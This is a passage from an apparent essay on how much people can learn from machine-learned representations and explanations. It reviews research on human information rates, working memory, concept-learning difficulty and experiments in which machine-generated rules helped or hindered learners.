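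Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, quantifies this objection. It takes 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each and samples them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second. The calculation treats every posture as equally likely at every moment, although a leg in mid-stride can reach only a few positions in the next tenth of a second. The true figure must therefore be lower, by an amount that depends on how well an observer can predict the movement.

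Other researchers dispute that the rate is fixed. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) separated what people could predict about a moving target from the surprises they had to correct for, and found that the information in the corrections rose with task difficulty. By contrast, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated that the mental control of attention and choice has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits a second.

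These results make any precise figure doubtful, but they don't suggest that people can consciously absorb thousands of bits a second. People might still learn a machine's distinctions unconsciously, through long exposure. Zheng and Meister answer a similar suggestion with an experiment on kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even if their brains adapted perfectly, they would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This makes mass absorption of data look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out learning a single distinction by exposure, which may also need only a few bits.

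### Chunks in working memory

Short-term memory also limits how much a person can take in. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can hold seven items in mind at once, plus or minus two. Papers such as *Artificial Stupidity*, which is about giving machines human limits, still repeat his figure. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the number is nearer four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

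Both limits apply to chunks, which are familiar units such as the 020 in a London telephone number. A chunk can contain any amount of information. Seven random decimal digits hold about 23 bits, but seven random words from a list of a thousand hold about 70. Recoding puts more information into each chunk. The string 101000100111001110 has eighteen digits, too many for most people to hold, but someone who has learned to read binary digits in threes, with 101 as 5 and 000 as 0, needs to remember only 504716.

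William Chase and Herbert Simon studied chunking in chess in 1973. They showed positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds, and asked each to rebuild the position from memory. The master correctly placed far more pieces than the others when the positions came from real games, but his advantage largely vanished when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and stored each group as one chunk, rather than having a better memory in general.

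The random board is the more realistic starting point for someone learning a machine's representation. Her existing chunks match patterns that people have already noticed, so a distinction that nobody has drawn before won't fit them. She has to build new chunks first, which takes practice and is possible only if the material has regularities.

Training also seems to increase how much people can store far more than how fast they can take it in. The champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits held about two hundred times Miller's seven, but took them in at only 4.9 bits a second. Memory athletes typically imagine placing the items along a walk through a familiar neighbourhood, and they have to place them one after another.

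### What happens as an explanation grows

Lage and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), gave people explanations written as "if ... then" rules. They varied the number of lines, the number of terms per line, how often terms recurred, and whether a recurring combination had a name. For example, a rule set about gardening could repeat "windy and dry" in every line, or define "harsh" once as "windy and dry" and then use that word. The researchers expected names to save time by shortening the lines.

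In an earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people instead responded faster when the combination stayed unnamed. Extra lines and new concepts both slowed them down, but a new concept had a larger coefficient than an added line in the regression on response time (8.44 against 3.77 in one setting and 4.6 against 3.3 in the other). None of the changes had much effect on accuracy, and people could still apply the longer rules.

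The words were new, the session was short, and the rules stayed in view. A gardener who used "harsh" every day would presumably stop having to look it up, and the name could then save her time. The study measured the burden of learning a chunk but ended before the chunk could help.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The models all made the same predictions, but some used few input features and others many, and participants saw either a model's workings or only its output. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But they were no better at following its advice when the advice was good, and seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its sizeable mistakes. The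 researchers suspect information overload. If so, attending to how the model worked left people with less attention for judging whether its answer made sense in the case at hand.

Explanations of image classifiers often use hundreds or thousands of concepts, such as "sink" or "striped". Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran human studies for *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* and put the useful maximum at 32 or fewer. This limit concerns the practical usefulness of one kind of explanation, so it may differ from Miller's and Cowan's limits on what a person can hold in mind. Cutting a thousand concepts to 32 also requires choosing which ones to keep. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations of the same model changed greatly with the set of images used to produce them.

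The clearest measurements of the trade-off come from Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Participants saw a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1, and had to find a path that collected as much reward as possible. Their only guide was a coloured map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. The researchers generated the maps by maximising

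I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where X is the square, Y its reward and Z the region that contains it. The first term favours maps that reveal the rewards. The second is the map's complexity, the number of bits it keeps about which square is which, and a larger β leads to fewer regions. For comparison, the researchers also made maps that grouped squares by column or row. These could be just as complex as the good maps but told people less about the rewards.

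Fifty-one people took part, and the analysis left out six of them for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. On a grid with random rewards, people's ranking of the squares got worse as the map's error in predicting rewards grew (a correlation of −0.83), and so did the paths they chose (−0.68). Reported mental workload rose with complexity (0.53). On a grid where rewards fell off smoothly from one square, the correlation with workload was only 0.23 and could have been chance. Combining both grids, the fitted line was

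workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

so going from a map with one region (0 bits) to one with four equal regions (2 bits) raised the predicted score from about 80 to 147. A second experiment, with 47 people and rewards attached to colours, confirmed that misleading maps made people's rankings worse, but found no reliable link between a map's error and the paths they chose.

The samples were small for 15 maps, and a grid of 25 squares is much simpler than a neural network. Still, comparing the column and row maps helps separate the amount of detail from what the detail is about, which other studies of explanation length tend to mix. Extra detail made the task more demanding, and it improved people's understanding only when it was about the rewards.

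### Thirty-four million labels

In 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a study whose largest dictionary listed 34 million features of one model's internal states. Suppose that each feature has a short text label, and a researcher gives each label one minute. Without a break, she would need

34,000,000 ÷ 525,960 minutes in a year ≈ 65 years.

At 2,000 working hours a year, it would take her 283 years.

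Reading takes up little of this time. A label of twelve words has about 60 characters and so about 60 bits, which takes six seconds to read at 10 bits a second. The rest of each minute is for looking at examples and judging whether the label is right. Reading alone would take about six and a half years for the whole list. Labels also don't describe how features work together. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs of features, and at a minute each they would take more than a billion years.

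People can use machine information without reading all of it, just as they use libraries without reading every book. A researcher can search the labels, take a sample or ask for a summary.

Search helps the birdwatcher a great deal when she knows what she is looking for. Picking one item out of 34 million takes only log₂(34,000,000), or about 25 bits, which is 2.5 seconds at 10 bits a second. She wants one distinction, so the size of the dictionary hardly matters once somebody has found the right entry. But to search text she needs a word for the thing, and the label has to contain that word or something close to it, so concepts that machines have and people lack are the hardest to find this way.

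A random sample needs no search term and is good for estimating proportions. At a minute each, a thousand labels take about 17 hours to read. If none of them concerns birdsong, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the features do. There could still be some 100,000 birdsong features. If there are only ten, she would have to read about 8.8 million labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take nearly 17 years without a break.

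A summary covers every feature but merges most of them. If it sorts the dictionary into 32 equal groups, the most that Ramaswamy and colleagues found useful, each group contains more than a million features. As with the red and green lights, a reader can't see differences within a group from the summary alone. The differences that remain depend on the question the summary was made to answer, as with the maps that showed columns instead of rewards. If a machine writes the summary, the researcher also needs a way to check what it left out, which again requires searching and sampling.

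She could also share the work. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would finish the list in about 71 days. But each would have seen only 34,000 labels, and they might all miss a pattern that connects labels in different people's shares.

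## Which distinctions can people learn, and which resist training?

Once the birdwatcher has found the right entry among 34 million, she still has to learn the distinction it describes. Some distinctions are far harder to learn than others, even when they divide the same objects and take the same time to show. Psychologists have compared such distinctions in the laboratory since the 1950s, mostly with simple shapes.

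### Six ways to split eight objects

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of how people learn to divide eight objects into two groups of four. The objects varied in three features, such as size, colour and shape, each with two values. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many of them are the same problem with the features swapped. Choosing the black objects, for example, has the same structure as choosing the large ones. Grouping equivalent problems together leaves six types. The table gives one example of each.

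| Object | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large black square | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| small black square | A | A | A | A | A | B |
| large black triangle | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| small black triangle | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| large white square | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| small white square | B | B | A | B | B | A |
| large white triangle | B | A | B | B | B | A |
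| small white triangle | B | A | B | B | A | B |

In the first experiment, people saw one object at a time, guessed its group and learned from their mistakes. Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. Anyone who only memorised the eight labels would have found all six types equally hard, so people must have been using regularities in the groups.

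Type VI is the parity rule from the switch panel, with only three features. An object is in group A if it has an even number of the features "small", "white" and "triangular". There are only eight objects, so people can memorise them instead of using the rule.

Laboratories have replicated the result many times, but the advantage of Type II over Types III to V appears less consistently than the rest of the order. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports a replication with 228 people recruited online, 38 for each type. The Type I group learned within two or three blocks of 16 trials, about as fast as people in a laboratory. The other groups needed nearly twice as many blocks as people in a laboratory, and many participants never mastered the problem. Error rates on Type II were close to those on Types III to V.

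### Do people find short rules easier?

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) proposed that a rule's difficulty is proportional to the length of its shortest formula. The formula may use only "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. The shortest formula for Type II is "black and square, or white and triangular", which has length 4. Listing its four members in full would take 12 mentions, three for each object.

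Feldman tested 41 kinds of rule on 215 people. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. People studied the complete set, divided into examples and non-examples of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the same amoebas one by one. Accuracy fell as the formula for the rule got longer. People also did better when the examples were the smaller group, which would explain why they find "black and square" easier than "black or square" although both formulas have length 2. Together, the two factors accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

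For the six types, Feldman's lengths matched the order of difficulty exactly. But Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter formulas for some of the types with a standard method from circuit design. For Type III, Feldman's formula amounts to "black and not both small and triangular, or white, square and small", which has length 6. "Large and black, or small and square" picks out the same four objects with length 4.

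| Type | Rule for group A | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Best score using one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | black | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| II | black squares and white triangles | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| III | large black objects and small squares | 6 | 4 | 75% |
| IV | at least two of large, black and square | 6 | 5 | 75% |
| V | black, but the two small triangles swap groups | 6 | 6 | 75% |
| VI | an even number of small, white and triangular | 10 | 10 | 50% |

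The corrected lengths come from *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, a review of the field by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013). Type III has the same corrected length as Type II, though people usually find Type II easier. Types III, IV and V differ in length, but people find them about equally hard.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also question the choice of "and", "or" and "not". If formulas could also use "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both, the predictions would get much worse. Type VI, the hardest type, would need only three mentions, one for each feature, while the easier Types III and IV would still need at least four.

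People rarely think in minimal formulas. In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe, people learned which positions of three switches turned on a light, then described the rule. Only 2% of their descriptions were minimal formulas. Many used terms that such formulas don't contain, such as numbers or "in the same position". One problem that every theory had predicted to be hard was easy, because people noticed that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". A rule's difficulty depends on how long it is in the terms the learner uses.

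Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, gives an explanation that does not depend on formulas. It asks how often an object stays in its group when one feature changes. In Type II, changing the size never moves an object out of group A, while changing the colour or the shape always does. The three proportions are therefore 1, 0 and 0. In Type III, each of the three changes leaves half of the members in the group, so the proportions are ½, ½ and ½. Vigo treats the three numbers as a point in space and measures its distance from zero. That is 1 for Type II and √(¼ + ¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.87 for Type III. A greater distance means more regularity. Dividing the size of the group by one plus the distance gives the complexity:

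- Type I: 4 / (1 + 1.41) = 1.66
- Type II: 4 / (1 + 1) = 2.00
- Types III and IV: 4 / (1 + 0.87) = 2.14
- Type V: 4 / (1 + 0.71) = 2.34
- Type VI: 4 / (1 + 0) = 4.00

This reproduces the human order, apart from a small gap between Type V and Types III and IV. It also suggests why Type II might be easier than Type III. Anyone who notices that size never matters can ignore it and has only four combinations left to learn.

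But on Feldman's full set of rules, Vigo's measure explains only about 42% of the variation in difficulty. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird instead count the separate possibilities a learner has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features, which explains 57%. Their count is two for both Type II and Type III, so it can't explain the difference in difficulty between them. Each of these theories leaves much of the difficulty unexplained, and none would reliably predict how hard a particular machine distinction is to learn.

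Description length also predicts difficulty when features vary continuously, though less well. In Fass and Feldman's *Categorization Under Complexity* (2002), 14 people played a video game in which they had to tell allied spaceships from enemy ones by the height of a tube and the radius of a pod. The two measurements formed a 4-by-4 grid, with four squares belonging to the target group. Fass and Feldman described the group using rectangles and measured the length of the description. Naming a 2-by-2 block takes log₂(10 × 9), or about 6.5 bits, because there are ten sizes of rectangle and nine places for a block of that size. Naming four scattered squares separately takes about 29 bits. The full measure also included the bits needed to describe any errors in the rectangle description, as in the two-part sum for compressing data. People did worse when descriptions were longer, and description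 length accounted for about 38% of the variation in performance across people and rules.

### When an approximate rule is good enough

Formula length measures a rule that gets every case right. Learners with limited memory may settle for one that is right most of the time. Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, model learning as the best lossy compression of the examples. The learner sorts objects X into mental concepts C so as to minimise

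I(X; C) + β × (average error).

The first term is the number of bits the concepts contain about which object is which. The error combines mistakes about an object's label with mistakes about its features, and β sets how much errors matter. When β is zero, all objects merge into a single average. As β grows, the learner keeps more separate concepts, until every object has its own. The model therefore ranges from remembering a typical case to remembering every example.

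Imel and Zaslavsky fitted the model to data from two earlier experiments. It explained 93% of the variation in how people sorted drawings of rockets, and 82% for ellipses that varied in shape and brightness. Older models with more adjustable settings had explained more than 99% for the ellipses. The new model has only two such settings, but Imel and Zaslavsky also tried three ways of applying the concepts to new objects, and a different one worked best in each experiment. This choice gave the model more freedom to fit the data than the two settings alone would.

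For the six types, they raised β step by step as a stand-in for practice. The model got the general order of difficulty right but did not make Type II easier than Types III, IV and V. A model based on similarity has trouble with Type II because its two groups have the same average. Each object scores 0 or 1 on each feature, with 0 for large, black and square. In Type IV, the average member of group A is (¼, ¼, ¼) and the average member of group B is (¾, ¾, ¾), so two typical cases are enough to sort every object correctly. In Type II, both averages are (½, ½, ½), so a learner who stores one typical case per group can't tell the groups apart.

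The two approaches also differ in what they imply about partial learning. Someone who looks only at colour gets six of the eight objects right in Types III, IV and V. In Type II, the same strategy gets four right, which is no better than guessing, and the learner must also consider shape to do better. Types III to V should therefore look easier than Type II in a short lesson that tolerates mistakes, but harder when people train until they make none. The online learners fit this pattern loosely, since many stopped short of mastery and showed little advantage for Type II. However, that experiment was not designed to test this idea, and the learners may have paid less attention.

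It would help to know whether rough versions of the rule behind a machine's distinction already work. If they do, a learner can improve gradually from feedback, which she can't do with a parity rule.

What people choose to remember may also depend on what they expect to need. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns from simple parts. They could save any pattern they made and reuse it later. In one experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one, so it made sense to save whatever had already been useful. In the other, groups of four patterns shared a hidden component, and saving it early made the next few patterns easier to build. People's choices fitted a strategy of saving what would be useful later, and models that compressed only past patterns did not reproduce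 those choices. The proposed strategy doesn't specify how people predict future patterns, so it is less precise than the models it was compared with. It does suggest that a pupil is more likely to form a new concept if the lessons lead her to expect more uses for it.

### Distinctions that people learn but cannot state

Anyone can put the six rules into words, but the psychologists F. Gregory Ashby and W. Todd Maddox have studied categories that are much harder to describe. Many of their experiments use striped discs that vary in stripe width and tilt. In a **rule-based** task, people can reason their way to a rule such as "wide stripes are A". In an **information-integration** task, they have to combine the two dimensions before they decide.

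Suppose the stripes on a disc vary in width and tilt, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and the disc belongs to group A when the two numbers add up to more than 10. A disc with width 7 and tilt 5 is in A, and one with width 7 and tilt 2 is in B. The formula is short, but people see stripes rather than numbers, so they find it hard to say how wide a stripe has to be to make up for a smaller tilt. If the discs are spread evenly over the range, the rule "wider than 5" is right 75% of the time. Someone who scores 90% on new discs must therefore be using both dimensions, even if she describes her method differently.

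People can learn such categories by guessing and finding out at once whether they were right. How they practise matters more than it does for rules they can state. In experiments by Ashby, Maddox and their colleagues, delaying the feedback by a few seconds harmed information-integration learning much more than rule-based learning. Looking at labelled examples without guessing was also a poor substitute for practice with feedback. A second task that occupied working memory, however, mainly disrupted rule-based learning.

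Ashby and Maddox explain these results with two learning systems in the brain, one that tests rules consciously and one that slowly connects what people see with what they do. Other psychologists, including Robert Nosofsky and Ben Newell, argue that a single system could produce the same results, partly because the two kinds of task differ in difficulty. On either view, people can learn to draw a distinction without being able to state it. A researcher who only asked the birdwatcher for the rule could therefore miss that she had learned the distinction.

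A probe has the same form as the rule for the discs, so people might learn to recognise a machine's feature even if nobody finds a good label for it. But the discs vary along only two dimensions, both plainly visible, while a probe may combine thousands of numbers that correspond to nothing a person can see. The experiments with discs don't show that people could learn to combine such numbers.

### Chicks and speech on paper

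A skill that seems impossible to put into words may just not have been described well yet. Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professional sorters examine a tiny structure inside the vent, and traditionally learned the skill through long practice. Philosophers and psychologists often cite these sorters as experts who can't explain what they know.

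In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested this with the help of a very experienced sorter. They worked out where to look for a small bump that is usually rounded in males and flat or hollow in females, and explained this on a single instruction sheet with simple drawings. People with no experience did little better than guessing on a set of photographs, but after reading the sheet they did about as well as professionals.

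Sorting photographs was easier than the real job, in which a sorter has to handle a live chick, expose the right spot and decide within seconds. People learned none of this from the sheet, but they did learn the visual distinction and applied it to photographs in minutes. Beginners had struggled largely because they didn't know where to look. More practice would have fixed this slowly, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that the distinction could only be learned through long exposure.

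People needed far more than one sheet to learn to read speech from a spectrogram. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time shown left to right, frequency bottom to top, and stronger sound as darker marks. It contains much of the information in speech, but most people see only grey smears. The vowels and consonants overlap, and the same consonant looks different before different vowels.

Victor Zue, a speech researcher at MIT, taught himself to read speech spectrograms over several years, with more than 2,000 hours of practice. Around 1980, Ronald Cole and his colleagues tested him on sentences he had never seen, including nonsense he could not have guessed from context. He labelled more than 80% of the speech sounds correctly. He could also explain many of his decisions as he made them, and he taught courses in the skill. His case differs from that of the striped discs because he could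 state much of the knowledge he used, although it took him a very long time to acquire.

Zue's skill is perhaps the closest human precedent for reading a machine's code by eye. It shows that at least one person could learn to read a dense display that evolution had not prepared anyone for, but we can't tell from one expert how many people could do the same. Zue also already knew the vowels and consonants and was learning a new way to recognise them, whereas someone who studies a machine's internal states may have to learn an unfamiliar code and unfamiliar categories at the same time. Even after he had learned the distinctions, applying them took a lot of effort, and he worked through a sentence much more slowly than a listener hears it.

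### A cursor driven by brain signals

Experiments on monkeys have tested more directly how existing patterns of brain activity limit learning. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues placed electrodes in the part of a monkey's brain that controls arm movements. A computer turned the activity of several dozen neurons into the movement of a cursor on a screen. The monkey got a reward for moving the cursor to a target, so it had to learn which brain activity moved the cursor where.

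The activity of many neurons rose and fell together, and about ten dimensions were enough to describe most of their shared activity. For example, suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, so that their activity is (1, 1), (2, 2) or (5, 5). If the computer moves the cursor according to the sum of the two rates, the monkey can control it with patterns it already produces. If the computer then reverses the direction, the monkey can still control the cursor by using the same patterns for different movements. But if the computer uses the difference between the rates, which is zero for all of these patterns, the monkey has to produce a new pattern, such as (5, 1), to move the cursor.

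Sadtler and colleagues compared these two kinds of change with the real recordings. Within a single session of a few hours, the monkeys learned many of the mappings that needed only familiar patterns, but made much less progress with those that required unfamiliar ones. This suggested that the structure of the brain's existing activity limited what it could learn.

In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days to learn instead of a few hours, and introduced the hardest mappings in small steps. The monkeys learned to control the cursor with mappings that had seemed out of reach, and new patterns of brain activity appeared as they learned. The earlier result had therefore measured only what the animals could learn quickly.

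The monkey experiments are an imperfect guide to how people might learn a machine's distinctions. The monkeys had to produce patterns of activity, whereas a person has to recognise patterns in what she sees or hears. The cursor also gave them continuous feedback that few lessons about a machine's internal states could match. And the experiments changed the mapping between a few dozen neurons and a simple movement, so they don't show that every code is learnable with enough time. The warning about short experiments carries over best. If a group fails to learn a distinction in an afternoon, the next step is to try several days of training, starting with easier versions.

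### Choosing examples for a forgetful pupil

A better choice of examples can also help. In 2014 Kaustubh Patil, Xiaojin Zhu and colleagues asked which examples a teacher should choose for someone who can't remember them all. They modeled a learner that classifies each new object using only a few stored examples, picked more or less at random. They then used an algorithm to search for the set of examples that would help this learner classify new objects best.

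The algorithm favoured clear cases and left out ambiguous ones, because a forgetful pupil may recall a borderline case without the others and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The idealised pupil of teaching theory, by contrast, learned a rectangle partly from borderline cases, the points just outside its corners. When Patil and colleagues tested the recommended sets of examples on people, those based on the forgetful pupil worked better than those based on a pupil with unlimited memory.

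The test objects varied along only one dimension, and a teacher needs a reasonable model of the pupil before an algorithm can choose the pupil's examples. Training only on clear cases also has a drawback, since a birdwatcher might learn a familiar difference between the most typical songs instead of the one the machine uses. A teacher could start with the clear songs and add the disputed ones once the birdwatcher sorts the clear ones reliably, much as Oby and colleagues moved their monkeys towards the harder mappings in stages.

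## When does a written rule from a machine help a learner?

A teacher who can state a rule may not need to choose examples. Beginners could sort photographs of chicks with just one instruction sheet. But a person wrote that sheet for other people, and a machine's rule may be accurate without being useful to a reader.

### The human window

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, discussed learned rules in terms of a "human window", the range of programs that people can follow. A program can fall outside this window because it stores or calculates too much.

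A noughts and crosses program could store the best move for each of the 5,478 positions that can arise. Another could store only the rules and play out every continuation, but there are 255,168 complete games from an empty board. Both programs would play perfectly, but neither would help a person much. People prefer something in between, such as "if your opponent has two in a line, block the third square".

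Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, similarly held that a person should be able to understand a rule and check it by applying it mentally to any case. He thought some programs of his time failed the first requirement and almost all failed the second. Rules that computers learned from examples had often been opaque, so he had chess experts break a difficult endgame into nine smaller questions, and the computer learned a small decision tree for each.

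Shapiro also described what can happen when people can't follow a program. In 1975 output fell sharply at a steel mill run by the Dutch company Hoogovens, which had recently installed an automated control system. The operators didn't fully understand how the system worked, so they intervened late, once something was clearly going wrong, and the mill produced less than plants with traditional controls.

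Michie soon tried learned rules as teaching material. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, mention experiments between 1984 and 1986 that used such systems to teach children elementary algebra, and call the pilot results positive.

### Grandparents disguised as chemistry

Three decades later, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues claimed the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong criterion in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Given the earlier algebra pilot, it is the first only if the criterion is read strictly, as requiring a measured gain over people who study only the examples. The team's program, Metagol, uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a short set of logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one.

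The hidden concept was "grandparent". X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The researchers disguised the family tree as made-up chemistry, replacing the people with two-letter codes and "grandparent" with "exothermic".

The participants were 43 cognitive science students who had studied logic and logic programming. One group of 22 saw the examples, tried to state the rule and took a seven-question quiz. They then saw Metagol's rules and took an equivalent quiz. The other 21 spent the first stage on an unrelated task, then saw the rules and took the quiz.

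Only one student found the correct rule from the examples. The other 21 in that group averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The group that went straight to the rules averaged 4.33, so practice with the quiz can't account for most of the improvement.

The low starting score probably makes the benefit look too large. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held between two given items, so guessing yes or no on those five would give an average score of 2.5. Students who scored below that had presumably left questions unanswered or chosen "don't know", and the rules may have made them more willing to answer. Even so, 4.33 is well above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

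Whether the students learned anything new is less clear. They all knew what a grandparent was, and anyone who recognized the disguised relation could use that knowledge. In a companion experiment with 78 students, those who could correctly name a disguised relation also answered more questions about it. The definition appeared again beside the first question, so that experiment at least partly measured how well students could answer with the definition in front of them. The chemistry experiment shows that a machine's rule can help people when examples alone don't, but people already had the concept it described.

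The hardest relation in the companion experiment was "ancestor", which only 32 of the 78 students named correctly. Its definition is short: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of some ancestor of Y. But the reader has to apply the second half again for every extra generation, so even a rule that is easy to store can require too much calculation.

### Three rules for winning a game

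The same research group later asked whether a machine's rule could make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the effect of an explanation as

accuracy after examples and explanation − accuracy after examples alone.

An explanation is beneficial if the result is positive and harmful if it is negative.

Their program learned to win at noughts and crosses as X, the player who goes first. The researchers gave it the idea of a pair, which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. It learned three rules:

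- **To win in one move**, complete a line.
- **To win in two moves**, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- **To win in three moves**, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two.

Suppose X has the top-left corner and O has the top middle square. X takes the centre, which makes one pair along the diagonal, so O has to block in the bottom-right corner. X then takes the middle-left square and threatens to complete both the left column and the middle row, and O can block only one.

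X could also have made exactly one pair by taking the bottom-right corner. O would then block in the centre, which would give O a pair in the middle column. X would have to block that pair and would lose the chance to make two pairs safely. Someone who remembers only "make one pair" from the three-move rule can't tell the good move from the bad one.

### The two bounds of the cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that a rule helps only within a **cognitive window**, which limits both how large the rule can be and how much mental effort it takes to apply.

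The size limit comes from counting the programs a learner might have to consider. A clause is a single "if" statement in the program. Suppose that there are m templates for the shape of a clause, p relations to put in it, and at most j conditions. Each clause then has up to 1 + j places to fill, one for its conclusion and one for each condition, and each place can be filled in p ways. That makes m × p^(1+j) possible clauses, so the number of programs with n clauses is

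B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

The experiment had four templates, two relations ("make a move" and "count the pairs") and at most two conditions, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses. If a group can understand at most four clauses, its bound is 32⁴ = 1,048,576 programs. Ai and colleagues predicted that a rule would do harm if it came from a space larger than the group's bound.

The other limit compares ways of finding a move. The work needed to apply a rule is the total number of symbols evaluated. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. A request for a legal move, which includes the board, counts as 12. The answer contains both the old board and the new one and counts as 21. A final "true" counts as 1, which brings the total to 34.

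They compared this work with that required by a program that can only make moves and recognise a win. In the example, four squares are empty after X takes the middle-left square. Looking ahead means considering four replies by O and three moves by X after each, or 12 continuations. Counting pairs avoids this search. By their measure, the learned rules took less work for two-move and three-move wins, but not for one-move wins, where both programs look for a winning move. They predicted no benefit where the learned rule saved no work.

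The accuracy of this measure depends heavily on what the learner can already see at a glance. A check such as "X has two pairs" counts as only 13 symbols, although a beginner may have to inspect eight lines to make it. The researchers left the work of counting out of the measure and taught everyone about pairs during training. For someone without that practice, the formula would underestimate the effort of using the two-move rule.

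### The Island Game

Most adults already know noughts and crosses, so the researchers disguised it. In their Island Game, nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. The territories correspond to the squares, and the islands and resources to the eight winning lines. The strategy is the same, but players can't see the lines as straight rows.

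Participants first chose a move in 15 positions, five for each kind of win. They then worked through nine training examples, choosing between two moves in each. After each choice, one group saw only the correct answer. The other also saw an explanation, in words and pictures and based on the learned rules, of why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't. Everyone then chose moves in 15 more positions, which were rotated and reflected versions of the originals. This final test included no explanations, so it measured unaided access.

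The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. The researchers put the size limit for these participants at two clauses.

| Rule | Clauses | Within the size limit? | Cheaper than looking ahead? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | yes | no | no clear difference |
| Win in two moves | 2 | yes | yes | better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | 7 | no | yes | worse (p = 0.005) |

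A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. The two-move rule satisfied both limits and helped. The one-move rule was short enough but saved no work. The three-move rule did save work, but it was too long, and people who studied it got worse at finding three-move wins. Ai and colleagues attribute this harm to partial learning, as when the player remembers only "make one pair".

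The difficulty with the three-move rule was probably keeping its conditions together and applying them in the right order, rather than receiving it. Each of its seven clauses takes 5 bits to pick from 32 possibilities, so the whole rule takes 35 bits, which a person could receive in a few seconds at 10 bits a second. Better training might overcome the difficulty, so the result doesn't show that the rule was unlearnable.

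A small group of students at the University of Bamberg also played the game. The analysis compared seven who saw explanations with two who didn't, and found no significant effect. With groups this small, it was very unlikely to find one even if the explanations made a difference.

### How strong is the evidence for the window?

Before inventing the Island Game, Ai and colleagues ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. The participants were undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. None of the trials showed a consistent effect. The researchers thought that the adults knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the children.

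These reasons are plausible, and redesigning the game was a sensible response, but the researchers proposed the reasons after seeing the results. The children's results also don't fit the theory well. If the explanations were too much for the children, the window would predict harm, not an inconsistent effect. Only one of the five samples showed the pattern clearly.

For that analysis, the researchers kept only the 58 of 90 people whose initial scores were within one standard deviation of the average for every kind of position. This removed people who were already too good to improve and people who struggled with the screen. Selecting on scores from before the training shouldn't favour either group, but it limits the result to middling beginners.

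The evidence for harm is also stronger than the evidence for benefit. The researchers treated results with a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Because they tested three kinds of position, a common precaution would be to divide this threshold by three, which gives about 0.017. The harm from the three-move rule meets the stricter threshold, but the benefit from the two-move rule does not.

A more serious problem is that the researchers inferred the size limit from explanations of their moves that some participants wrote after the final test. For three-move wins, the online participants' explanations rarely covered more than one of the rule's conditions about pairs, and the students' explanations rarely covered more than two. The researchers inferred limits of two clauses for the online group and four for the students. They then counted the harm from the seven-clause rule as confirmation that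 exceeding the limit is harmful.

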